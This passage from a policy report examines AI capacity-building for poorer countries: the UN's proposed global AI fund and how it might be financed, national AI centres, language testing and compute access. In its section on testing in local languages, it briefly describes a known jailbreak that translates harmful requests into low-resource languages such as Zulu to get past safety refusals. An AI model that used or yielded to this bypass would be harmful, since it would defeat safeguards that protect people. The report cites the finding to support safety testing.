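Donors also favour some regions over others. The UN counts 92 countries as least developed, landlocked or small island states, the three categories it considers vulnerable. Even if a fund that African governments have proposed reached all 54 African states, the recent announcements of AI money might not cover 48 of these vulnerable countries in other regions, ten of which are among the least developed. A fund meant to reach the countries others miss could start with those 48.

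Another weakness of sorting by country is that people with the same need often live in countries in different tiers. Nigeria and Niger both have millions of Hausa speakers, so a good collection of Hausa speech would serve both, but a donor who ranked applications by tier might never think of funding it.

### Three routes to AI capacity

The tiers form a ladder with frontier models at the top, and a government could easily conclude that it ought to climb all the way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), the UN's scientific body on the subject, disagreed in a brief on capacity-building in November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists the three routes it described:

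- using existing AI systems
- running or adapting openly available models
- building one's own

A country that wants to build its own AI can develop a narrow system for one task rather than a frontier model. The Panel advised starting with the problem, the available resources and national priorities, and then choosing the technology. It considers the effect of frontier models on the productivity of whole economies still uncertain, but it had firmer evidence for narrower systems. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN), reports that the Panel found documented benefits from task-specific applications in health and agriculture.

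The Panel concluded that results on every route depend on investment in data, suitable compute, skills, ways of working and institutions. Of these layers, it found that data and its governance had the highest reuse value but received the least investment. A model that Malawi downloads this year will look dated next year, but ten thousand well-checked questions in Chichewa can help adapt and test each new model. Donors probably neglect data because it attracts less publicity than a data centre, which a minister can open in front of cameras.

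The Panel added that developers can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The UN's 2025 report warns that scattered or outdated collections of such data are harder to build on, and that many countries struggle to maintain collections in languages with few written sources. To increase the supply of open-source AI resources, UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, recommends linking the world's fragmented collections through trusted hubs with common standards.

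Morocco shows that countries can combine these routes. At the United Nations' *High-Level Strategic Roundtable on Open-Source AI Models* (2026), a Moroccan speaker described a "national data factory" that would turn public records into material AI can use while protecting personal data. Morocco says it wants to become a producer of AI, but in September 2026 its digital ministry also announced, with the French company Mistral AI, two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that announcement. It also reports that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South.

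Part of that gap comes from a lack of internet access. About two billion people, 24% of the world's population, were still offline in 2026, and a better AI model does nothing for them. Usage is also a poor measure of benefit, because a student who has a chatbot write an essay counts the same as a nurse who catches an infection with its help. A programme that promised to raise the 16.2% could meet its goal just by handing out free accounts.

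### Testing in local languages

Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* notes that people speak more than seven thousand languages, but most AI systems support only a small number of them. The Panel's brief reports that, as a result, models perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

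The second consequence arises because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests largely with examples in English and a few other widely used languages. A model may then be able to answer a dangerous request in Zulu without having learned to refuse it. Yong, Menghini and Bach demonstrated this on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 by translating harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translating the answers back. For 79% of the requests, at least one of these languages produced a harmful answer, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the Panel's finding suggests that newer models still have this weakness.

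Attackers who don't speak Zulu can use free translation software to exploit gaps in a model's Zulu safeguards, so those gaps expose people in Oslo as much as people in Durban. A clinic in Durban needs to know whether the model misreads symptoms described in Zulu. Developers who want to prevent severe harm and a health ministry that wants a useful product both need skilled Zulu speakers to test the model, so paying those testers serves both safety and inclusion.

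Native speakers would write questions from daily life, including some in dialect, and local specialists would agree on the right answers. The testers would add requests that the model ought to refuse. They would give the model every question and request in both the local language and English, then compare the errors and refusals. Part of the test has to stay secret, or developers may end up training on it, and the testers have to repeat the test when a new version of the model appears. The Panel advises countries to run tests in local languages before they use a model in public services.

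A small national centre could check medical or farming advice on its own. It could not safely test the most dangerous requests alone, such as how to make a pathogen, because the testers would need specialist knowledge and would be handling hazardous answers. It would have to work with the developer or with a government institute that already tests frontier models. This could be an advantage, because the centre would bring something its partners lack and its staff would see how those partners decide what counts as a failure. If developers then tested for harms the centre had proposed, that would partly answer the complaint about agenda.

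Rich countries are in a weak position to lecture others about assessing the risks of public-sector AI. According to OECD figures cited by Boechat, 83% of member countries have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and one of the best-known objectors, supports local testing. She hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. She argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called there for helping countries check that AI systems work safely in local conditions, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language news report. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks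 worldwide* (2026) quotes Mottley as wanting every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants at the summit also urged support for keeping frontier models under human control. So at least in Bridgetown, a government that had complained about exclusion was asking for more safety work.

### A network of national AI centres

The UN supports the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which could spread this kind of skill. The UN advisory body recommended a similar network in 2024. Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development* describes the proposed network as a way to give researchers around the world computing resources and datasets. Saudi Arabia and Kenya later called on other governments to join them in setting up such a network.

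By February 2026, according to Digital Watch, 14 countries had nominated institutions. Six are in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa), five are in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam), and the other three are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. India's first nominee was the engineering institute IIT Madras, and Brazil chose two federal universities. The members had adopted a framework for cooperation, and six centres had met in Dakar. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" of services it can provide to the others. The network also planned blueprints for countries still without a centre. In July Guterres said that more than 20 countries had agreed to contribute, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

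All of this is organisational work. The training figures that speakers quoted at the February meeting come from the Saudi centre's own course. An exchange of offers also provides less than a supply of computing and data would, but it may still be useful, because a centre in Dakar can learn from one in Nairobi without waiting for a donor.

Membership is a bigger concern, because a country needs a centre to join and countries at tier 0 generally don't have one. Only four of the 14 members (Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Senegal) are among the least developed countries. Unless the blueprints come with money and staff, the network will mostly connect countries that have already made a start. Its first useful product might be a shared set of language tests, since several members could contribute cheaply and countries without a centre could use the results.

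### Does a minimum keep poorer countries as users?

Some critics think this kind of capacity-building makes dependence worse. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN has treated AI adoption as a prerequisite for development since 2019, and has favoured private investment and cross-border data flows. On this view, programmes that spread AI through poorer countries risk reinforcing their reliance on suppliers elsewhere. The minimum capacity supports this criticism to some extent, because one of its main parts is the ability to reuse models trained by others. A course that ends in a Microsoft certificate adds a little more support.

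The UN's 2025 report also warns that countries without capacity may become "merely consumers of, or resource providers for" technology from elsewhere, and it presents the minimum as a starting point they can build on. I think the Panel's brief offers a better reply, which is that a country that adapts open models to its own needs can have what the Panel calls "sovereign AI" without reaching the frontier. Most rich countries also use frontier models from abroad but, unlike Malawi, they can usually test a product, negotiate the price and choose another supplier if they dislike the terms.

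By that standard, the current minimum is incomplete, because the UN wants it to support "safe experimentation" but does not list the ability to test models among its parts. A designer could add a small testing team to the national centre and require that donor-funded applications can run on more than one supplier's model.

The critics have a stronger case about what happens after the first step. The UN concedes that countries at tier 1, like those at tier 0, find it extremely hard to raise money from private investors. Its proposed fund would concentrate on tier 0 and might close once it had met its goals. The UN hopes that reaching tier 1 will make it easier for countries to get development loans, and the fund could help some of them go further. But Malawi might finish its pilot, lose its priority for grants and still be unable to borrow, leaving it without the money to extend a working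 crop adviser to the rest of the country. A donor can reduce that risk by setting aside money for the following years before it pays for the pilot.

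## Raising the money and running a global AI fund

Malawi would need a donor for its crop adviser and for the years of support after the pilot. The UN would like that donor to be the Global Fund for AI, a proposed voluntary fund that would give every country a basic level of AI capacity. As of early December 2026, no government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund, and the General Assembly does not appear to have voted to create it.

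### How the proposal developed

The fund was the fifth recommendation of the UN advisory body in September 2024. It was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide" by helping countries understand what AI could do for their development, adapt and build models for local needs, and join international projects. An independent body would run the fund and collect contributions from governments and companies, in cash or in kind, such as computing time. The advisory body also wanted the fund to provide tools for testing models, which the UN later left out of its minimum AI capacity.

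The advisory body asked for a new fund because it thought no existing one had the scale or mandate for the job. The UN already had funds that pool donors' money for development projects, such as the Joint SDG Fund, but they had trouble raising private money, had little AI expertise and did not always pay anyone outside the UN.

Governments were more cautious when they adopted the Global Digital Compact a few days later. In the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" in consultation with potential contributors. This did not commit member states to creating a fund, and any contributions would be voluntary. Guterres delivered the options in July 2025. The UN's public tracker marks the task as completed and lists no next step.

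In that United Nations report, Guterres suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would go mainly to countries at the bottom of the UN's scale of AI maturity, and he expected it to move a first group of them up a level in two to four years. The report contains no budget for a typical country, so a finance minister could not tell from it why the job should cost $3 billion rather than $6 billion.

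By February 2026 Guterres had settled on the top of the range. "Our target is $3 billion," he told the New Delhi summit, adding that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). A few companies have revenue above $300 billion, so the comparison holds, but it only shows that the world can afford the fund, which was never really in doubt.

Guterres also told the summit that the General Assembly had encouraged his call for the fund, according to the United Nations text of his remarks. This overstated the Assembly's support, since it had only asked him for options. In the same speech he thanked governments for forming the network of national AI centres, as the South Asian Herald (2026) reported. Joining a network costs a government much less than paying into a fund, which probably explains why only the network had made progress.

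### What governments have done since

Developing countries have pressed for this kind of help for some time. In the United Nations record of an August 2025 debate, a delegate speaking for a negotiating group, apparently the G77, said the group had been flexible in the talks on AI governance. He warned other countries not to read this as a compromise on its core priorities, including capacity-building.

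The General Assembly had a good opportunity to back the fund in December 2025, when it reviewed twenty years of UN work on digital development. The G77 asked for stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer. The European Union and others preferred to keep to what the Compact already provided, and they largely prevailed, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that campaigns on digital rights. In the AI section of the resolution, the United Nations' *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, governments committed to using existing UN mechanisms and asked UN agencies to map their current training and set up a fellowship for officials. That section does not mention a global fund.

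Some governments worried that even the fellowship and its related measures would duplicate existing work, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. Governments did agree to a task force on financing digital development in general, which will sit under the UN's telecommunications agency and is to report in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The United Nations (2025) circulated a draft of the resolution four days before the General Assembly adopted it by consensus. Under that draft, the task force was to do this work "within existing resources". The draft also noted that governments will meet in 2027 to review the Compact, which would be the next obvious occasion to decide on the fund.

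Guterres has said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). But he leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so the fund is about to lose its main advocate. The Bridgetown summit that he closed in November ended with an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's account of the appeal mentions neither a global fund nor a sum of money.

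The United States, traditionally the UN's largest contributor, is unlikely to rescue a global AI fund. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, telling the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States could support a fund for data and training without contradicting him, because such a fund would not govern anyone. But a government suspicious of UN work on AI may still prefer to spend the money itself.

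### How far $3 billion would go

Dividing $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN considers vulnerable would give each about $33 million, and dividing $1 billion would give each about $11 million. Spread over four years, $33 million is about $8 million a year, enough to run a useful national AI centre. A centre with sixty employees at an average cost of $40,000 would spend $2.4 million a year on salaries and have nearly $6 million left for computing, data and training. The same money would do very little for a country's power grid or mobile network.

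Equal shares would also be strange, providing more than $3,000 per person in Tuvalu and about 25 cents per person in Ethiopia. The UN does not propose equal shares, and plans to start with a smaller group of countries. If that group had 30 members, each could receive $100 million, but the other 62 vulnerable countries would have to wait for a second round of fundraising.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year. The whole target for AI is about what that fund spends in a single year, so governments have raised larger sums when they cared enough about the cause.

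The UN's experience of raising money for digital work is much less encouraging. In 2023 the UN launched the Digital Cooperation Fund to support AI governance, digital public services and open-source software. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) puts total commitments at $8.6 million as of March 2026, from nine governments and three philanthropies, with the largest single commitment at $2 million. The AI fund would need about 350 times that total. The comparison is a little unfair, because the older fund pays mostly for coordination, guidance and meetings, and donors may find it easier to justify paying for something that farmers or patients use. Still, the UN would approach many of the same donors for the AI fund.

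Donors also have many other requests to consider. The Panel and the Dialogue depend partly on voluntary contributions, including for the travel of delegates from developing countries. In resolution 80/118, the UN General Assembly invited voluntary contributions to a technology bank for the least developed countries and suggested exploring voluntary funding for a second technology programme.

### Grants from governments and foundations

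Guterres's report lists several ways to raise the money, with grants from governments and philanthropies at the core. Donors would pay into one pool, countries would apply with a plan and a budget, and the fund would pay for the plans it approved. Pooling would spare small ministries from writing a separate application and report for each donor. Grants are also almost the only realistic choice for the poorest countries, because services such as crop advice in Chichewa are unlikely to earn enough to repay a loan.

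Grants are vulnerable because donor governments must fund them from their budgets, where AI training competes with vaccines, food aid and domestic hospitals. A new government can also cancel its predecessor's promises. The report acknowledges "growing fiscal pressures" and argues that cutting back on AI now would be short-sighted, but every department will make the same argument to the finance ministry about its own spending.

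Guterres also suggests paying some grants by results, as the AIDS fund does. The AI fund would agree on targets with a country and release more money as the country met them. This reassures donors, but a government with no cash cannot hire engineers before it is paid, so the first payment would have to come in advance. The choice of target for later payments matters a great deal. Paying Malawi when it publishes a strategy would produce only a strategy, while paying when farmers in two districts are still using the crop adviser a year after its launch would be more likely to produce a crop adviser that works.

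### A voluntary levy on technology transactions

The most ambitious option is for a group of large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower rate, and the latter is roughly a quarter of the world's annual economic output. If the companies spread this over four years, they would need between $1.5 trillion and $7.5 trillion of transactions a year.

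A platform that handles $500 billion of sales a year would give $250 million at the higher rate and $50 million at the lower one. The fund could reach its target in a year with twelve such platforms at the higher rate or sixty at the lower one, but it is hard to name sixty companies of that size.

Guterres cites Unitaid, a global health agency, as a precedent. A small charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid since 2006, an average of about $130 million a year through 2025. At that rate, the AI fund would take about 23 years to raise $3 billion. Digital sales are far larger than ticket sales, so a technology levy might well raise money faster.

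The bigger problem with the precedent is that France and the other governments that adopted the charge imposed it by law, so no airline could undercut its rivals by refusing to collect it. Guterres's other precedent, the funds that many countries use to extend telephone service to remote areas, also generally relies on compulsory payments from telecoms companies. The proposed technology levy would be voluntary, so each platform would do best if its competitors paid and it did not, and any of them could stop paying after a bad quarter.

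A few governments could instead impose the levy at home and send the proceeds to the fund, much as France did with airline tickets. That would remove the incentive to opt out within those countries. But the levy would then be a tax on mostly American companies, and the US government has threatened tariffs against countries that tax them. Guterres also suggests small donations from exchanges that trade cryptocurrencies and similar assets. These would also be voluntary and would rise and fall with the market.

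### Bonds on the vaccine model

Bonds would let the fund spend donors' future payments immediately. Guterres's model is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which raises money for Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries get vaccines. It works in this order:

1. Donor governments sign legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years.
2. The World Bank, which manages the facility's money, issues bonds against those promises.
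3. Investors buy the bonds, and the proceeds go straight to Gavi for its vaccination programmes.
4. As the donors make their yearly payments, the facility repays the investors.

Suppose ten governments each promised the AI fund $30 million a year for ten years, or $3 billion in total. If investors wanted 4% interest, the fund could raise about $2.4 billion at the start by selling bonds, and the remaining $600 million or so would go to the investors. The fund would have less to spend overall, but it wouldn't have to wait up to ten years for the last payments. Gavi found this worthwhile because the bonds nearly doubled its funding in its first five years.

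Bonds do not create new money, though. Investors lend against donors' legally binding promises to pay, so the fund cannot issue a bond until governments make those promises, which it currently lacks. Bonds do help protect the fund against unreliable donors, because a later government cannot easily cancel a binding promise.

Guterres thinks bonds would suit large AI infrastructure such as data centres, which cost a lot at the start and bring long-term benefits. Bonds do suit the building and its power supply, which may last for decades. But the chips inside will be outdated within a few years, and donors could still be paying for them long after the country had thrown them away. Paying for a vaccine over twenty years makes more sense, because a dose given in the first year can protect a child for life. The fund would do better to spend bond money on things that keep their value, such as power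 connections and well-checked collections of local data, and pay for chips out of each year's income.

### Debt swaps

In a debt swap, a creditor government cancels part of what a poorer country owes, and the debtor agrees to spend an equivalent sum on AI. The agreement could include milestones, such as training a certain number of specialists or installing a minimum amount of computing equipment by a given date. Suppose a country owes $40 million, payable at $5 million a year for eight years. The creditor cancels the debt, and the country spends $5 million a year on its AI centre instead.

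In this example the government spends just as much as before, so the swap doesn't provide the "immediate fiscal relief" that Guterres says swaps would bring. The government still benefits, because the money pays local salaries instead of leaving the country, and it no longer has to find foreign currency for the creditor (although it will need some for imported servers). The swap would provide fiscal relief only if the creditor cancelled more debt than it asked the country to spend.

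If the country was never going to repay in full, the swap could even leave it worse off, because it would have to spend money that it might never have repaid. The creditor would look generous for giving up money it did not expect to receive. Swaps also direct help to countries that owe money to willing governments, and these may not be the countries with the least AI capacity. They also commit part of a poor country's own budget to AI, when the money might be better spent on health. Governments that already object to others setting their agenda have reason to examine that commitment closely.

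### Loans from development banks

The fund could also work with multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank. Governments own these banks, which lend to poorer countries on easier terms than private banks do. If the fund gave a country $30 million and a bank lent it $60 million, the country would have $90 million to spend, and the fund could say that each dollar of grants had attracted two more. The banks know how to finance infrastructure and already deal with the finance ministries of all the countries involved. Guterres suggests that they might also help to run the fund.

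But the country has to repay the $60 million. A data centre that rents space to local companies might earn enough to do that, but taxpayers would have to cover the repayments for a free service for farmers or patients. Countries can use such loans more easily once they have some paying customers and an institution that can manage a large project, so the loans will mostly help countries that have already made some progress.

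The same is true of a related proposal to use grants to protect private investors in local AI companies against losses. The United Nations expects this to become viable only after a country has secured the minimum AI capacity. In the poorest countries, then, the fund would have to rely on grants, whether donors pay them yearly or use bonds to provide the money sooner.

### Gifts of training, computing and data

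Some of the help would be in kind. Guterres proposes a service that would, at a country's request, match its needs with what companies, universities and governments can offer, which could include training, computing credits and datasets. One of his examples is Possible, an organisation that worked in remote parts of Nepal. It trained community health workers in AI-assisted diagnosis and set up open-source patient records. It also used donated equipment to connect patients to distant clinics, which was useful because the people who received the equipment also learned how to use it.

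In another example, a German government course for policymakers is credited with a success rate of more than 87%, measured by the share of graduates who "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This is harder to assess, because a country has one national strategy and an official can hardly implement it alone. Perhaps the figure counts graduates who worked on a strategy. A fund that pays by results would need to define them more clearly.

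Gifts also make a fund look larger than it is. If a cloud company donates $100 million of computing at its list price, the gift may cost the company much less, and the country receiving it might have paid less for similar computing elsewhere. Thirty such gifts would meet the $3 billion target on paper, but if each was worth $40 million to the country that received it, the countries would have gained only $1.2 billion. It would be safer to report gifts separately from cash and value them at the lowest price the country could have obtained.

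### Who would control the fund

Guterres sketched the fund's management in a single paragraph and offered the AIDS fund as a model. The two compare as follows.

| | Proposed AI fund | AIDS fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits at the top | A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including representatives of recipients | A board of donor and recipient governments, NGOs, companies, foundations and affected communities |
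| Who assesses proposals | Independent technical panels | An independent Technical Review Panel |
| Who advises | A group that includes smaller donors and civil society | NGOs and affected communities have seats on the board itself |
| Who checks the spending | Independent evaluators, with a public report each year | An independent Inspector General |
| What recipients can block | Not specified | Any board decision, if enough of them vote against it |

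The last row matters most for the complaint about voice. The AIDS fund's board has twenty voting members, ten representing donor governments, companies and foundations, and ten representing recipient governments, NGOs and affected communities. The board tries to reach consensus, but if it votes, a motion needs two-thirds of each group. When everyone attends, four members of the recipients' group can stop a decision that every donor supports.

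Guterres called for "balanced representation" when he described how the AIDS model might apply to AI, but he did not say how many seats recipients would have on the AI fund's committee or whether they would have a vote. A country could decline to apply for a grant, but that would not help it change the rules on who qualifies, what the fund pays for or when it closes.

A designer could copy the AIDS fund's double majority for those decisions and leave individual grants to the technical panels, so that no government votes on its own application. Donors may object that they have to answer to their taxpayers, but they accepted equal voting in the AIDS fund, which has paid out more than $65 billion. They may have been more willing there because the results were easier to count, in patients treated and deaths avoided.

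The AIDS fund also gives recipients influence at home, through national committees that design the programmes. In Malawi, a similar committee for an AI fund could include farmers' groups as well as the digital ministry. This would not give Malawi a say in frontier-risk rules, because the AI fund would not write any. It would give the country real power over how the help is delivered, which is a smaller but worthwhile gain.

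Guterres wants contributions and decisions to be public but proposes to report spending only in total. An outsider might learn that the fund had approved a project, but not what it cost or which company received the money. Publishing each contract would fix this at little expense.

### Companies as donors and suppliers

The contracts matter because some donors would also be sellers. Guterres suggests that companies could provide services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". He argues that poorer regions will become "new markets for innovation, services and growth", and he told the New Delhi summit that the fund would benefit the businesses building AI. Critics who suspect that capacity-building is a sales campaign could cite these statements.

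One could reasonably reply that a voluntary fund has to give companies some reason to contribute, and that a sale can benefit the buyer too. I find this more convincing for access to markets than for access to talent. A poor country with forty good AI engineers gains little from a programme that helps a foreign company find and hire them.

Tech Policy Press argues that any voluntary mechanism must prevent conflicts of interest, and that the UN needs clear, consistent criteria for vetting outside money. It also notes that the UN's own digital office has only a few permanent posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding, which makes it awkward for the office to turn donors away. The fund could at least bar companies from the committee while they are bidding for contracts, and open every large purchase to competing bids.

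### Does the world need another fund?

Governments that worry about duplication have a point. Guterres himself warns in his report that funds may compete, pay twice for the same expertise and produce many pilot projects that nobody expands. He proposes a forum where donors would meet every quarter, share their plans and agree on how to measure success. The forum would be cheap because it would not hand out money, and donors could start it without waiting for the fund.

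There have already been many announcements of AI funding, but a large announced total does not show that a country such as Tuvalu or Nepal can get a grant. In 2025 an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion fund, twenty times the UN's target, and the European Union announced €200 billion for AI investment. The European money is largely for Europe, and Guterres notes that several announcements did not identify the source of the money.

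The remaining choice is between creating a new fund and adding an AI programme to an existing one. A separate fund could justify its own board and specialists if it had $3 billion, but the overheads would be harder to defend if it had only $100 million. In that case, the UN would do better to open an AI programme within the Joint SDG Fund. It would first have to change the fund's rules so that the programme could pay national governments directly, hire people who understand AI and give recipients a vote. Donors could then see a few projects working before deciding whether to pay for something larger.

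## Giving countries access to computing power

Malawi can download a model for its crop adviser for free, but it has to pay for the chips to run it. Most AI work uses graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and few countries have many of them. A donor could easily spend its entire AI budget on GPUs and have nothing left for the people who would use them.

### Where the chips are

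Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Hawkins and Boxi Wu, researchers who worked together at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the best-known map of AI computing power in 2025. They looked up which data centres of the large public cloud companies offered AI chips, and found 132 such hubs. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 33 countries had at least one. Twenty-four of these countries had chips suitable for training models, while the other nine had only chips for running finished ones. The United States had 26 hubs, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

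According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, American companies run 87 hubs. That is far more than the United States hosts, so at least 61 of them are in other countries. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by the same researchers, therefore asks how much compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country can have a lot of compute on its territory while foreign companies own it and supply the chips.

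Location still matters, because a government can regulate machines on its own soil. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins call the countries with chips for training the "Compute North", those with only chips for running models the "Compute South", and the rest the "Compute Desert" in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. A government in the Compute North could require data centres to report large training runs, while one in the Compute Desert has no such data centres to inspect and so has less to bargain with when other countries write the rules. The distribution of chips therefore bears on the complaint that poorer countries have too little say, as well as the complaint that they benefit too little.

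The map counts sites, so a hub with 500 chips looks the same as one with 50,000, and it leaves out machines that universities and companies keep for themselves. *The geography of AI compute*, an article on the OECD's own mapping method, notes that governments treat compute as a strategic asset but don't systematically track where it is.

Newer figures suggest that Africa has not caught up. The continent has less than 1% of the world's AI data centres, according to Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, and about a fifth of its people. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* puts the effect in terms of time. A start-up in a G7 country can try a new version of its model every 30 minutes during training, while its African counterpart may wait up to six days. (UNDP is the UN's development agency.)

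### Credits on a foreign cloud

The quickest way to supply computing power is to give people credits with a cloud company. Recipients need an internet connection and an engineer, but no new building or power line. A $100,000 gift would rent a server with eight of Nvidia's older but still popular H100 chips for about five months at the rate cloud companies advertised in October 2026.

When donated cloud credits run out, the user has to pay full price or stop. A farming service that thousands of people rely on can't easily stop, so the donation may win the cloud company a paying customer. A ministry can protect itself by using an open-weight model, keeping its own copies of the data and checking in advance that the service runs on a second company's machines.

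The cloud company sets the price and terms, and its home government can overrule it. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A government that ran its hospitals' software on a foreign cloud could lose access in the same way, although the Nayara case did not involve AI chips.

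Public institutions can lend computing time too. Crane AI Labs processed Luganda, a Ugandan language, on Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* describes Crane as the first African language-technology company to run a model on such a system. Borrowed time suits training, because training happens in bursts and a company can take the finished model home, but it is a poor way to run a service that farmers call every day.

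The supplier doesn't have to be American or European either. In November 2025 the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that Cassava Technologies, an African group, would give some of the foundation's grantees access to compute. The grantees work in eight countries, none of which would have to build anything. Four of the countries (Ethiopia, Liberia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone) are among the least developed.

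### India's subsidised national pool

India has gone much further than any poorer country in paying for its own computing power. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, a little over $1 billion. Private companies bid to supply the chips, and they own and run the machines. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for access through a portal, and the government pays part of the bill for those it approves.

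By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 GPUs and 190 approved projects, according to IANS (2026). Government bodies had 78 of the projects, start-ups and other small firms had 76, and academics and researchers had 27.

The price is low. The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reported in July 2025 that users paid an average of ₹65 (about 70 cents) per GPU-hour, and ₹92 (about a dollar) for an H100. The ₹65 average covers very different chips, so someone training a large model will pay more.

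The pool's main problem has been finding enough users, and two counts show most of its GPUs idle. According to a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, obtained by The Economic Times, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to projects, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of the total. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) gives a higher count, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use and just over 300 users. That 38% matches the share assigned in the letter, so the higher count may include GPUs that projects had received but not switched on.

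*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government told parliament in August 2026 it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. That is only about ten days of use for each chip in the pool. But the total can't include the largest grants, because Sarvam, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

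TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse of cheap chips to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Even when a subsidy covers half the bill, a university must pay the other half, which many can't afford.

People in the industry interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) had other complaints. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant, said that leases end after seven days, which is risky for anyone partway through adapting a model, and that founders want predictable access more than cheaper compute. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, pointed out that nearly half of the mission's budget goes to compute and only a small part to data. Subbarao argued that even 50,000 H100s could not make up for having too little training text in Indian languages.

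A government official admitted in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that, in response, suppliers may sell spare time abroad at commercial rates and the government will buy five years of time on the next 10,000 GPUs in advance. The advance purchase should reassure the suppliers' investors, but it moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to taxpayers. At ₹115 an hour, the average price from the first three rounds of bidding, five years of 10,000 GPUs would cost about ₹50 billion before users paid anything. That is nearly half of the mission's budget, and the chips will be old by the end of the five years.

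Still, the pool has helped produce Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), as well as speech and video models from other recipients. A poorer country could copy the competitive bidding and the choice of suppliers on a smaller scale. It would do better to start with a few hundred chips, offer longer leases and add more chips when there is a queue.

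### Shared regional centres

A group of countries could share one cluster, built where the power supply is best. Malawi and its neighbours would then not each have to hire specialists in cooling and networking. The host country would have legal control over the machines, so the other members would need a treaty or contract that stopped it from taking priority in a shortage. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), an Oxford white paper that compares nine global funds, associates the more effective ones with independent review bodies, and a regional centre could use such a body to decide whose jobs run first.

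The members also need good connections. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile phone operators' association GSMA, warns that Africa depends on a handful of undersea cables, which makes links slow and easier to disrupt. A farmer will not notice if a text answer arrives a fifth of a second later, but if a cable broke and there was no second route, every service in the region could stop at once.

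The nearest thing to a regional centre now running in Africa is commercial. In March 2025 Cassava announced what it called Africa's first "AI factory", a data centre built to Nvidia's specifications. TechCentral reported that Cassava might spend up to $720 million on sites in five countries and expected to have 3,000 GPUs running in South Africa by June. In May 2026 the Cape Town site was still preparing to open, according to ITWeb. By November it had just over 2,000 GPUs, so Cassava delivered about two-thirds of the expected chips roughly a year late.

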